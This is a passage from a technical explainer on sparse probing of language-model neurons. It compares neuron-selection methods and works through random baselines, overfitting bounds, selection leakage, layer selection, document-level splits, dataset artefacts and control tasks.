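2. Calculate how the cost would change as each neuron enters or leaves the set. This defines the flat surface, called a cutting plane.
3. Find the set of at most k neurons with the lowest possible cost according to all the planes so far.
4. Fit the classifier to that set. If its real cost equals the lower limit, stop, since no other set can do better. Otherwise, add a new plane and return to step 3.

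Step 2 takes little compute because fitting the classifier also produces a number αᵢ for each example. This number is zero for examples that the classifier gets right by a comfortable margin, and it has opposite signs for the two classes. The slope for neuron j is −(γ/2)(Σᵢ αᵢaᵢⱼ)², where aᵢⱼ is its activation on example i. So a neuron outside the set looks promising if it separates the examples that the current classifier gets wrong or only narrowly right. Neuron 4 could be added this way once neuron 3 was in the set.

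The algorithm is still slow in the worst case, but Bertsimas and colleagues found in their simulations that it usually reached the best set early and spent most of its time proving that no other set was better.

### The preliminary filter and the final fit

Running these methods on every layer of every model would have taken too long, so Gurnee and colleagues filtered the neurons first. For each combination of model, layer and property, they kept the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference of class means. That is half of a layer's neurons in the smallest Pythia model and one sixteenth in the largest. For optimal sparse probing, they kept only the top 50 and stopped the search after 60 seconds.

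The filter makes the search feasible, since 50 neurons contain about 537 million sets of eight. But it brings back the weakness of scoring neurons one at a time. In the invented example, a filter that kept two of the four neurons would discard both members of the best pair, and the optimal method would then return neurons 1 and 2 as provably the best pair remaining. A filter that keeps 1,024 neurons probably loses little, but one that keeps 50 could easily remove a neuron that is useful only for correcting another.

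Gurnee and colleagues fitted a new logistic regression on the k chosen neurons alone, whichever method had chosen them. The L1 penalty shrinks weights towards zero, and a support vector machine optimises a different loss, so if they had kept the original weights, differences between probes could have come from how each method sets weights as well as from which neurons it chose. They also used balanced class weights, which make errors on the rarer class count for more. Without them, a probe for a property that occurs in 11% of examples could achieve a low training loss by rarely predicting it.

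### How the methods compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared five methods of selecting neurons with random selection, for k from 1 to 8. For each combination of model and property, they took the held-out F1 in the best layer, then averaged these scores. They did not include adaptive thresholding in the comparison.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
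| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of class means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1-penalised regression | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The differences between the selection methods are small. At k = 1, the difference of class means does as well as any other method and takes a fraction of a second. L1-penalised regression does worst there, presumably because a neuron's weight in a large probe reflects what it adds to hundreds of others, not how useful it is alone. By k = 8, L1-penalised regression scores highest.

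The provably optimal method doesn't come first everywhere in the table. Its proof concerns the hinge loss on the training data, while the table reports F1 on held-out data. The method was also restricted to 50 neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues say that it often ran out of time, especially at larger k. They also say they often had to set the squared-weight penalty fairly high to speed up the search.

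They suggest using a fast score to find promising neurons and layers, then an optimal method to improve and verify the choice. They recommend the difference of class means for experiments that must run quickly, and adaptive thresholding for a wide range of k.

The methods don't rank the same way in every study. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the difference of class means with L1 selection on artificial sentences in which some concepts were correlated. In Pythia 70M, L1 selection did better at small k, and the difference of means overtook it between k = 5 and k = 10. Gurnee and colleagues' averages show the reverse pattern. The two studies used different data and measures of success, so the cause of the reversal is unclear, but neither method looks like a safe default.

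Probes with similar scores can also use different neurons. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selected neurons for recognising machine-written text, once by their individual AUROC and once with an L1 penalty, and the two selections barely overlapped. For four of the text generators, L1 selection kept 58 to 74 neurons and the AUROC ranking kept 238 to 784, yet a probe restricted to the L1 selection lost less accuracy. One would expect this if the best individual neurons often duplicate one another, like neurons 1 and 2 in the example. For text from Cohere's model, however, the AUROC ranking needed fewer neurons.

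Measuring directly how much a shortcut loses requires an exhaustive search, which is feasible only on small problems. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports such a search on small sparse autoencoders trained on synthetic data. Choosing the latents with the highest individual F1 scores came very close to the best F1 that any set could achieve, but it took more latents. A simple ranking may therefore be good enough to detect a property but overstate how many dimensions the property needs.

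### What random neurons can do

The first row of the table is the most important. A probe on eight random neurons reaches an average F1 of 0.755, which many readers would take as a sign that it had found a concept.

The F1 scores partly reflect a baseline of about 0.33, the average score from labelling everything positive in these datasets. One random neuron scores 0.24 above that baseline, compared with 0.50 for one well-chosen neuron. At k = 8, random neurons achieve nearly three quarters of the best method's improvement over the baseline.

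Gurnee and colleagues say they applied the filter in all their experiments, so the random neurons presumably came from the 1,024 that already differed most between the classes. That would inflate their score, and so does taking the best layer. Neurons drawn at random from a whole layer chosen in advance would probably score lower.

Even so, other studies have found a lot of information in neurons that nobody would have selected. Dalvi and colleagues kept the 10% of dimensions at the bottom of their ranking and trained a new probe on them to predict English parts of speech from a translation model. It reached 80.6% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for the top 10% and 93.5% for all dimensions. When they had instead kept the original probe and set all the other dimensions to zero, the bottom 10% had scored only 15.8%. The ranking therefore identified the dimensions that the first probe relied on,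 but a second probe could extract much of the same information from the rest. (Guessing each word's most common tag scored 91.6%, so even the top 10% did not beat a simple word list.)

*NeuroActiSep* (2026), which predicts factual errors from MLP neurons, compared selected neurons with random ones from the same layers. On questions from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, the selected neurons predicted errors better than random ones did on average, for every model and number of neurons tested. The advantage was clearest with very few neurons, and a few hundred random ones recovered much of the signal.

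A raw score is therefore weak evidence that the selected neurons are special. A better measure is the margin over random neurons from the same layer, with the same k and the same filter. In Gurnee and colleagues' averages, this margin is 0.26 for the difference of means at k = 1 and 0.135 at k = 8. So an F1 of 0.83 from one neuron is stronger evidence that the selection is special than an F1 of 0.89 from eight. These averages cover very different properties, though, so a claim about one property needs the random baseline for that property.

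### Separating the ranking from the classifier

A probe's score depends both on which neurons it receives and on how well it uses them. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, pointed out that earlier studies had mixed up these two factors. Dalvi et al. and Torroba Hennigen et al. had each used a probe to rank dimensions and then judged the ranking by the accuracy of the same kind of probe. The strength of the classifier can therefore make a ranking look better or worse than it is.

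Antverg and Belinkov therefore tested every combination of ranking and classifier. They ranked the dimensions in three ways: by the weights of a linear probe, following Dalvi and colleagues with a small change; by the Gaussian probe's greedy search; and by the differences between class means, which needs no probe. They added the reverse of each ranking, which puts the supposedly worst dimensions first, and a random order. They then gave the top k dimensions from each of these seven rankings to a linear classifier and a Gaussian one, for k up to 150.

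They ran this on multilingual BERT and XLM-R, another multilingual model. For each model, they tested 156 configurations, each combining one of nine languages, a grammatical attribute such as gender or tense, and one of three layers.

In almost half of the configurations, the proper rankings beat the random order, which beat the reversed rankings, as expected, whichever classifier used them. In some of the others, once k was large enough, the Gaussian classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the linear classifier did with its own best ranking. In others, the linear classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the Gaussian classifier did with its own. Anyone who compared only the two complete methods in these configurations would have credited the winner's ranking for an advantage that came from its classifier.

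Antverg and Belinkov traced the two patterns to different causes. A control task with random labels showed that the Gaussian classifier was better at memorising which label goes with which word. Most part-of-speech configurations fell into the first pattern, and memorising helps with part of speech because words like "the" and "she" always or nearly always have the same label. In the second pattern, few or none of the informative dimensions had a Gaussian distribution, so the Gaussian classifier modelled them badly, and its accuracy sometimes fell below that of always guessing the most common label.

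With the same classifier, a ranking usually did better than a random order, and a random order better than the reversed ranking. But a classifier didn't always do best with its own ranking. The linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking when it used few dimensions, and with its own when it used many. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that greedy search finds the first few dimensions well but then misses useful combinations and dimensions that aren't Gaussian. When they later changed the activations and observed the model's output, the ranking based on class means did best.

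Gurnee and colleagues present optimal sparse probing as an answer to this problem. If a search has proved that no other set of k neurons gives a lower loss, a poor score can't be due to a poor ranking. The score then shows how well this classifier can do with k neurons. This matters most for negative results. When a heuristic finds no good single neuron or pair, a better one might still exist. A completed search over all the neurons would rule that out for the training data.

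In practice, the guarantee covers only 50 neurons that a ranking has already picked, holds for one loss and one penalty, and lapses when the search runs out of time. It also does not address the other half of the problem, because a set that is optimal for a linear classifier may still score well through memorised words and may not be the best set for a different classifier. Gurnee and colleagues took a simpler precaution that does more to prevent the mix-up. They fitted the same kind of logistic regression after every selection method and included random neurons, so differences between the rows of their table come from the choice of neurons.

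## How far a limit on dimensions prevents overfitting

The argument for sparse probes is that a probe with few weights should have little capacity to fit accidents of the training data. This is largely true, but searching for the right neurons adds back some capacity to overfit. Limiting the number of dimensions also does not prevent a probe from fitting dataset artefacts.

### Why a dense probe can fit any labels

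A linear probe on a layer of d neurons perfectly fits n examples labelled 1 or −1 if w·aᵢ + b = yᵢ for every example i. These are n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, so when n is at most d + 1 they have a solution for any labels, except in degenerate cases such as two examples with identical activations. A probe on 16,384 neurons can therefore fit any labelling of 16,385 examples, even a random one.

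A probe can do more than this, because a classifier only has to put each example on the right side of a boundary. Cover's theorem (1965), reviewed in *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026), gives the number of labellings that a linear classifier can achieve. For a probe with a constant b, the share of labellings it can fit equals the chance of getting at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This share stays close to 1 until n approaches 2d, then drops steeply. With 16,384 neurons, a probe can fit nearly every labelling of 32,000 examples and almost none of 33,500.

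Many probing datasets are far smaller than that. *RAPTOR* (2026) describes few-shot probes on six datasets at 28 layers of a language model. A linear classifier could separate the training data without error in 152 of the 168 cases, though the labels were real, so some of these sets would have been separable anyway. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a dense probe that used 8,192 activations and only 100 examples to predict whether Llama 3.3 70B would sidestep a request, mostly by asking a clarifying question. Perfect training accuracy was guaranteed, so it was not evidence that the probe had found a real signal. On held-out examples, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) reached 0.866. A dense probe can evidently find something real despite its capacity to overfit, but showing this requires a score on fresh examples.

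### How a limit of k shrinks the choice

A one-neuron probe is defined by a threshold on the neuron's activation and by which side of the threshold counts as positive. On n examples, one neuron can give at most 2n different labellings, so a choice of d neurons gives at most 2dn. For 16,384 neurons and 100 examples, that is at most about 3.3 million of the more than 10^30 possible labellings.

Statisticians summarise capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which a class of classifiers can produce every possible labelling. For linear classifiers on all d neurons it is d, or d + 1 with a constant b. Abramovich and Grinshtein (2017), in *High-dimensional classification by sparse logistic regression*, prove that for classifiers with at most k non-zero weights and no constant, it lies between k log₂(2d/k) and 2k log₂(de/k), where e is about 2.718. For a layer of 16,384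 neurons, this gives:

| Neurons the probe may use | VC dimension, at least | VC dimension, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 30 |
| 8 | 96 | 199 |
| 256 | 1,792 | 3,810 |
| All 16,384 | 16,384 | 16,384 |

So the capacity of a probe that uses k of d neurons grows roughly as k log(d/k) instead of d. The logarithmic factor comes from searching for which neurons to use. If a researcher had fixed eight neurons before seeing any labels, the VC dimension would be 8. Using the labels to choose the eight raises it to at least 96, so most of an eight-neuron probe's capacity comes from the search rather than its weights.

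Abramovich and Grinshtein also bound how much worse a fitted sparse probe will be on new data than the best possible one. Under a sparse logistic model whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the gap shrinks in proportion to

√(k ln(de/k)/n).

By this formula, an eight-neuron probe needs about 6.4 times as many examples as a one-neuron probe for the same guarantee. The bound contains an unspecified constant, so it is better for comparisons like this than for predicting the error. It also describes a difficult case, but when few examples lie near the boundary between the classes, the gap can shrink as fast as 1/n.

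The VC dimension is also a worst-case count. Training the probe on random labels, as is done to calculate its selectivity, measures how much it can memorise on the dataset being studied.

The limit also has a drawback, because some properties need many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that detects falsehoods, using true and false completions of factual statements. Sparse probes did poorly, and performance kept improving until k reached about 1,024, where accuracy was 90% in the best layer. They suspect that the larger probe detected the model's confusion at an unexpected completion rather than truth.

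### What the best noise neuron scores

How well can a one-neuron probe do when no neuron carries any information? For a single noise neuron and n balanced examples, the correlation between activation and label varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of d independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about √(2 ln d). So the strongest correlation among d noise neurons, in either direction, is about

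r = √(2 ln d / n).

If the activations are bell-shaped within each class, a threshold halfway between the class means then classifies a share Φ(r/√(1 − r²)) of the training examples correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 10,000 neurons:

| Training examples | Largest correlation | Training accuracy, best noise neuron | Training accuracy, top eight noise neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
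| 200 | 0.30 | 62% | 77% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 54% | 59% |
| 20,000 | 0.03 | 51% | 53% |

The last column is a rough estimate for a probe on the eight neurons with the largest individual correlations. An exhaustive search over sets of eight would find a better set.

The number of examples matters much more than the number of neurons. With 200 examples, the largest correlation rises only from 0.30 to 0.36 when the search expands from 10,000 neurons to all 524,288 in the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied.

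These figures assume that the neurons are independent of the label and of one another, that the examples are independent, and that n is large enough for correlations to be roughly normally distributed. Real neurons often duplicate each other, so 10,000 of them give fewer than 10,000 independent chances of a lucky match, and the true maximum is lower. Even when its assumptions hold, the formula slightly overestimates the maximum, which is typically closer to 0.28 with 200 examples.

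Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derive the distribution of the largest correlation that a combination of several variables can reach by chance, including when the variables are correlated with each other. Their example uses gene measurements from 90 people. The Lasso selected 25 of 47,292 candidate variables to predict the activity of one gene, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the real values. Fan and colleagues argue that this correlation is impressive only if it is higher than the best 25 noise variables would usually reach. A calculation like the one above suggests that 25 variables picked from 47,292 independent noise variables would also reach about 0.9.

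Probing datasets are often large enough to make this a minor worry. Gurnee and colleagues' dataset on whether a person is alive has 6,000 sequences, half of them positive. At that size, the best of 16,384 noise neurons would reach about 52% on the training data, so chance selection can't explain a high score.

A noise neuron's accuracy falls to 50% on fresh examples, whatever it was in training. But if the training set is small, the search can still choose a noise neuron over a useful one. With 200 examples and 10,000 neurons, some noise neuron will usually score higher in training than a neuron whose true correlation with the label is only 0.2. The probe will then fail on held-out data even though the layer contained a useful neuron.

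### Keeping the test data out of the search

All this assumes that the test examples played no part in choosing the neurons. Using them for that is called selection leakage, and it inflates the test score because some neurons may be chosen for fitting those examples by chance.

In five-fold cross-validation, a researcher divides the examples into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and rotates until every part has served as test data. An easy mistake is to choose the neurons once, using all the examples, and cross-validate only the fitting of the weights. With 200 examples and 10,000 noise neurons, a probe on eight neurons chosen this way would score about 75% on the test parts. Choosing the neurons again in each rotation, using only the four training parts, would lower the score to about 50%, the correct score for noise. With 20,000 examples, the same mistake would add about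 three percentage points.

Researchers looking for disease markers among thousands of genes encountered this problem long before sparse probing existed. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) credits Ambroise and McLachlan with showing that selecting genes using all the samples severely biases the estimated error. *Molecular signatures from omics data* says that this mistake is common in published work and can produce perfect scores even when labels are assigned at random.

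Choosing settings causes a milder version of the same problem. If a researcher tries several values of k or of the penalty and reports the best cross-validated score, that score is too high. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, studied this with data in which the two classes did not differ. They also tested the standard remedy, nested cross-validation. Its inner loop divides each training set again to choose the settings. Its outer loop scores the finished probe on examples that influenced neither the choice of neurons nor the settings. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used this design to choose its penalty.

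A fixed test set can replace the outer loop. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, probed SAE latents from one middle layer in each of eight models, on four text-classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, the sentiment of product reviews, news topics and emotions. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Sample up to 2,000 training texts and 500 test texts per class, with the test texts taken from held-out data that came with each dataset. Remove duplicates, including any test text that also appears in the training data.
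2. Divide the training data into five folds. For each combination of folds, choose the 1, 20 or 100 latents whose firing has the highest mutual information with the label, and standardise them, using only the training folds.
3. Fit a logistic regression with each of six penalty strengths and keep the strength that does best on average over the left-out folds.
4. Refit the probe on all the training data and score it once on the test texts.

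For Pythia 6.9B, average test accuracy over the four tasks was 60% with one selected latent, 79% with 20 and 83% with 100. It was 46% with 20 random latents, and guessing would give about 35%. The selection never used the test texts, so leakage can't explain the 33-point gap between 20 selected latents and 20 random ones.

A dense probe on the model's residual stream scored 86%, and on average over the four tasks it did better on held-out texts than any of the sparse probes. It did so even though, on the two sentiment tasks, it had 4,096 inputs and at most 4,000 training texts and so could have fitted any labels. Limiting k therefore doesn't necessarily improve held-out accuracy, but it leaves a researcher with only a few latents to examine.

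### Picking the best layer

Probing every layer and reporting the one with the best test score also makes the test data part of the search. Hoeffding's inequality puts a limit on the damage. For a probe fixed in advance and m independent test examples, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). Setting this to 5% gives

ε = √(ln(2/0.05)/(2m)),

which is 0.043 for 1,000 test examples. To cover 32 layers at once, each layer may use only a thirty-second of the 5%, so 0.05 becomes 0.05/32 and the margin grows to 0.060. A best layer with a test accuracy of 0.55 would look better than chance by the first margin and not by the second.

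The margin grows slowly with the number of attempts. Trying every combination of 32 layers, eight values of k and five selection methods would produce 1,280 probes and a margin of 0.074. The inequality applies to accuracy, which is an average over examples, but not directly to F1 or AUROC.

Hoeffding's margin is a worst case, and the best score is usually inflated by less. If 32 independent probes all guessed on 1,000 balanced test examples, the best would score about 53% on average. Probes on neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation further. *To See or To Please* (2026) trained probes on random labels for 1,000 examples at every layer of three vision-language models, and none scored above 0.53 on held-out data.

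A few points of inflation matter a great deal for weak results and small test sets, though hardly at all for a probe that scores 0.95. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* tested whether a probe trained on one kind of conflict between a text and a model's own knowledge would detect another kind. At layer 18 the probe reached an AUROC of 0.90, and the comparison with random directions gave a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Correcting for the 21 layers tested raised the p-value to 0.93. Only the last layer remained significant, and only for some ways of generating the random directions.

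The remedy is to choose the layer using validation data and use the test data once. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, follows this rule and warns that its validation scores do not independently confirm the chosen layers. For one model, Qwen, the validation data contained only two unsafe actions. Balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight, so half of Qwen's validation score depended on those two examples.

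### Tokens from the same document

Both the noise calculation and Hoeffding's inequality count independent examples, and tokens from one document are not independent. They share a topic, an author and often the label. If each document contributes m tokens, the effective number of examples is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρₐρᵧ),

where ρₐ is the correlation between the activations of two tokens from the same document and ρᵧ is the same for their labels. Take 20,000 tokens from 100 documents, with a label such as language that is constant within a document, so that ρᵧ = 1. Even if ρₐ is only 0.1, the data are worth about 960 independent examples. The best of 10,000 noise neurons would then have a correlation of about 0.14 with the label, where the raw count of tokens suggests 0.03.

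Correlation between tokens from the same document also reduces the effective size of the test set. If 1,000 test tokens come from 20 documents, and the probe is either right on every token in a document or wrong on all of them, the Hoeffding margin for a single probe is 0.30, seven times the margin for 1,000 independent tokens.

Splitting the tokens at random makes matters worse, because it puts parts of the same document in both the training and test data. A probe can then score well by recognising the document. Researchers should keep each document entirely in one set, and do the same for any other group of related examples. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), for instance, groups its cross-validation folds by source passage.

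The effect of such a split depends on the property. *Learning to Read Out* probed Pythia 160M for categories of words, and under a random split, 37% of the positive test tokens had another form of the same dictionary word in the training data. When it kept all forms of a word on the same side of the split, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.874 to 0.841. Most categories lost little, but one fell to exactly 0.5, which is chance, so all of its above-chance accuracy under the random split had come from related word forms.

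Grouping isn't always necessary. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) makes an exception for claims about data with the same dependence between training and test examples. For example, a probe that will only monitor new tokens in documents it has already seen could reasonably use a random split. The exception doesn't cover claims about how a model represents a concept.

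### When the artefact has its own neuron

Suppose a researcher does all of this correctly, and a one-neuron probe still scores 95% on new documents. Sampling overfit is no longer a plausible explanation, but a dataset artefact is. It helps to separate three accuracies: accuracy on the training examples; accuracy on unlimited fresh examples from the same source, or source accuracy; and accuracy on examples in which the artefact no longer goes with the label, or concept accuracy. Then

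training accuracy − concept accuracy = (training accuracy − source accuracy) + (source accuracy − concept accuracy).

The first difference on the right is sampling overfit, which shrinks as n grows or k falls. The second is the part of the score that depends on the artefact. It comes from how the researcher collected the data, so a larger sample does not change it. An ordinary held-out test measures source accuracy, so it detects only sampling overfit.

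In a hypothetical dataset, an artefact matches the label on 95% of examples. One neuron tracks the artefact perfectly, and another tracks the concept with 90% accuracy. A search for the best single neuron should pick the artefact neuron, which scores 95% on both training and held-out data. On examples where the artefact is unrelated to the concept, the artefact neuron scores 50%, while the concept neuron still scores 90%.

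More data from the same source makes the probe more likely to choose the artefact neuron. With 50 training examples, the concept neuron would score higher by luck about one time in six. With 200 examples, this would happen about 3% of the time, and with 2,000 almost never. Allowing a second neuron wouldn't help, because the most accurate combination on this dataset follows the artefact neuron whenever the two disagree.

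Gurnee and colleagues argue that a sparse probe lacks the capacity to memorise correlated patterns, but this holds only for patterns that take many weights to express. Common artefacts such as text format, length and topic may need only one weight. They help predict the next token, so a language model probably represents them, perhaps more cleanly than the concept the researcher was looking for. A thousand more benchmark questions in the same format would not have stopped Devbunova's probe from learning that format.

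## Comparing the score with random labels and untrained networks

An ordinary held-out test misses one kind of memorisation. The same words appear in the training and test sentences, so a probe that has learned a label for each word will score well on new sentences, even if the model's activations encode nothing more than which words are present. To check for this, researchers repeat the probing procedure where it should fail, either on random labels or on an untrained network, and use the score as a baseline for the real result.

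### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the most common version of this check. They probed ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks, for part of speech, using 45 tags. Their control task works as follows:

1. List every word type, meaning every distinct word, in the text.
2. Draw a tag for each type at random, so that each tag is about as common as in the real data.
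3. Give every occurrence of a word its type's tag, whatever the sentence. If "run" draws the tag for adjectives, every "run" counts as an adjective.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these tags, and measure its accuracy on held-out text.
5. Subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

For a sparse probe, step 4 should include choosing the neurons again for the random labels, because searching for neurons increases how much the probe can memorise.

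Step 3 distinguishes a control task from simply shuffling the labels. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports a plain shuffle for a probe with three possible labels. Average accuracy over 13 models fell to 0.332, which is chance, while accuracy on the real labels ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. Shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries over to new examples, so even a probe that can memorise a great deal will score at chance on held-out data. The shuffle can expose leakage between training and test data, but it can't show whether a probe has memorised words, because it removes the link between a word and its label. Hewitt and Liang's control keeps that link, so a probe that memorised perfectly would correctly label every test word that also occurred in the training data.

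Their results for part of speech, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank limited to 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One small hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes look equally good on the real tags. The results on random tags show that the probe with 1,000 hidden units could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising words, though they don't prove that it did. Even the plain linear probe scored 71.2% on the random tags, so linear probes can memorise too.

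Dropout, which sets random inputs to zero during training, was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it didn't reliably raise the selectivity of probes with hidden layers. Training on fewer sentences did raise selectivity for part of speech, presumably because learning a general rule takes fewer examples than memorizing thousands of arbitrary tags.

Selectivity can also be negative. Hewitt and Liang tested probes that predict which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. The control randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control. The control score was higher because reading off a word's identity is easier than working out its place in a sentence, not because ELMo lacks syntax. *Geometrically Disentangling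 Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* gives the same explanation for negative selectivity on two similar properties. There, the control scores hardly changed as the model trained, so for many tasks the selectivity curve was just the raw score minus a constant.

### A limit on rank is not a limit on neurons

The rank limit in the table may sound like a limit on neurons, but it works differently. A linear probe for 45 tags has a weight matrix A with one row per tag and one column per activation. To limit its rank to 10, Hewitt and Liang write it as

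A = LR

where R has 10 rows and L has 10 columns. R compresses the activations into 10 weighted sums, and L computes the 45 tag scores from those sums. Each sum can draw on every activation. With 1,000 activations, this cuts the number of weights from 45,000 to 10,450, but the probe still sees all 1,000 activations. A probe limited to 10 neurons sees only 10 of them and has 450 weights.

A rank limit has no effect on a probe for a yes-or-no property, because the weight matrix has a single row and its rank is already 1, even if the probe uses all 16,384 neurons in a layer. The rise in selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0 therefore shows that restricting a probe can reduce memorisation, but it doesn't measure the selectivity of sparse probes.

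The earlier formula for noise neurons gives a rough estimate of how much a one-neuron probe could memorise, if we count word types instead of examples. Suppose that each word type has a random yes-or-no label, and that there are 10,000 independent neurons whose activations depend only on the current word. The best neuron would score about 54% with 2,000 equally common word types and about 68% with 100. Since a few words make up much of ordinary text, the effective number of types can be far smaller than the vocabulary.

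One neuron can't memorise a label for every word, but a search over 10,000 neurons could still find one that happens to sort the most common words correctly. Its score wouldn't fall to 50% on new sentences, as an ordinary noise neuron's would, because the same words would come up again with the same labels. A control task that repeats the search would detect this.

### Objections to control tasks

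In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues agree that probes need baselines but object to using control tasks. A control task removes ambiguity from language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The ideal solution is therefore a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training and guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. So choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues question penalising memorisation, since learning a language includes memorising words.

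They also reject the preference for simple probes, because if the aim is to estimate how much information the activations contain about a property, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. But they then show that BERT's vectors for the words in a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself, since one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from the vectors. A model could still change how easy the information is to extract, but they leave it to others to define that.

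This second objection is weaker against sparse probes, whose users want to know whether a few neurons make a property easy to read. The point about lookup tables still matters, and a probe can also rely on the word alone without memorising anything arbitrary. If a model's word vectors already place nouns in one region and verbs in another, a linear probe can separate them with one boundary, which it couldn't do for random tags. The probe would then have high selectivity even though context had added nothing.

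Pimentel and colleagues' alternative addresses this directly. They replace each contextual vector R with a vector c(R) that depends only on the word, and measure the gain:

gain = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

where H(T | R) is the uncertainty about the tag T that remains once we know R. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. A probe on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, left 0.39 bits, and a probe on multilingual BERT left 0.23. The gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in only five of 11 languages. In the others the estimated gain was slightly negative, which is impossible in theory and reflects the difficulty of training the probes on limited data. For the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better in every language, by at most 12%. Part of speech is evidently a poor choice of property for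 showing what a model does with context.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a different problem, which is that control accuracy depends on the network being probed. Hewitt and Liang had argued that only the probe itself can learn a control task, because the random tags are not in the representation. That implies control accuracy should be about the same for any network. Li and colleagues tested three methods on the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on a copy with all its parameters randomised. On the random copy, control accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for logistic regression and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a probe with hidden layers. For the third method, which trains a prefix that makes the model itself output the tag, it fell from 74.5% to 7.7%.

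The control accuracy therefore depends partly on how easily the activations reveal which word is present. In Hewitt and Liang's results, subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives a linear probe a control accuracy of 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. They concluded that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy on real tags might come from easier access to word identity, so a difference in selectivity between two layers or models can't be attributed to the probe alone.

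*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes models on counting the letters in a word, argues that a control task for words doesn't apply when the training and test data have no words in common. Memorising the training words would then not help a probe on the test. This is correct, but a probe could still use shared spelling or related word forms.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* reports selectivity for tasks on short word sequences, even though their training and test data also had no sequences in common. The score was R², the share of the variation in a numerical label that the probe explains. R² is negative when a probe does worse than always predicting the average. The control probes had a negative R², so selectivity was higher than the real score. In such cases, the raw score is more informative.

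### Controls for position

A control task can target any shortcut that its random labels preserve. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) built two control tasks around position in a text. They studied chains of thought, in which a model writes out steps before answering. They took the activation vector at one token of a chain and inserted it into a separate run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. Dense linear probes learned to predict this label from the vector for 25 tasks, with separate questions for training and testing.

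Vectors from early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score well by estimating how far along the chain a vector comes from, so Mehrafarin and Konstas trained control probes on two kinds of altered labels:

- The origin control gives all the vectors at one position the same random label. A probe can learn it only by working out the position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position. The success rate at each position stays the same, but the labels no longer depend on anything else about the vector.

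For Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes had an average AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.615 for the origin control and 0.552 for the within-position control. The average selectivities were therefore 0.221 and 0.284 for Llama, and 0.197 and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The within-position control is more useful here because it measures how much a probe could gain from the real relationship between position and success. On Llama, that gain was only about 0.05 of the 0.34 by which the real probes exceeded chance.

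On a task about causal judgement, Qwen's probe reached only 0.524 and did slightly worse than the origin control, a clear failure that the averages obscure. The controls also don't rule out that a probe has learned to recognise easy questions. Some questions presumably have many more recovering vectors than others, and shuffling labels across questions removes this difference, so a probe that had learned to recognise the easy ones would beat both controls. Shuffling the labels within each question would test for this.

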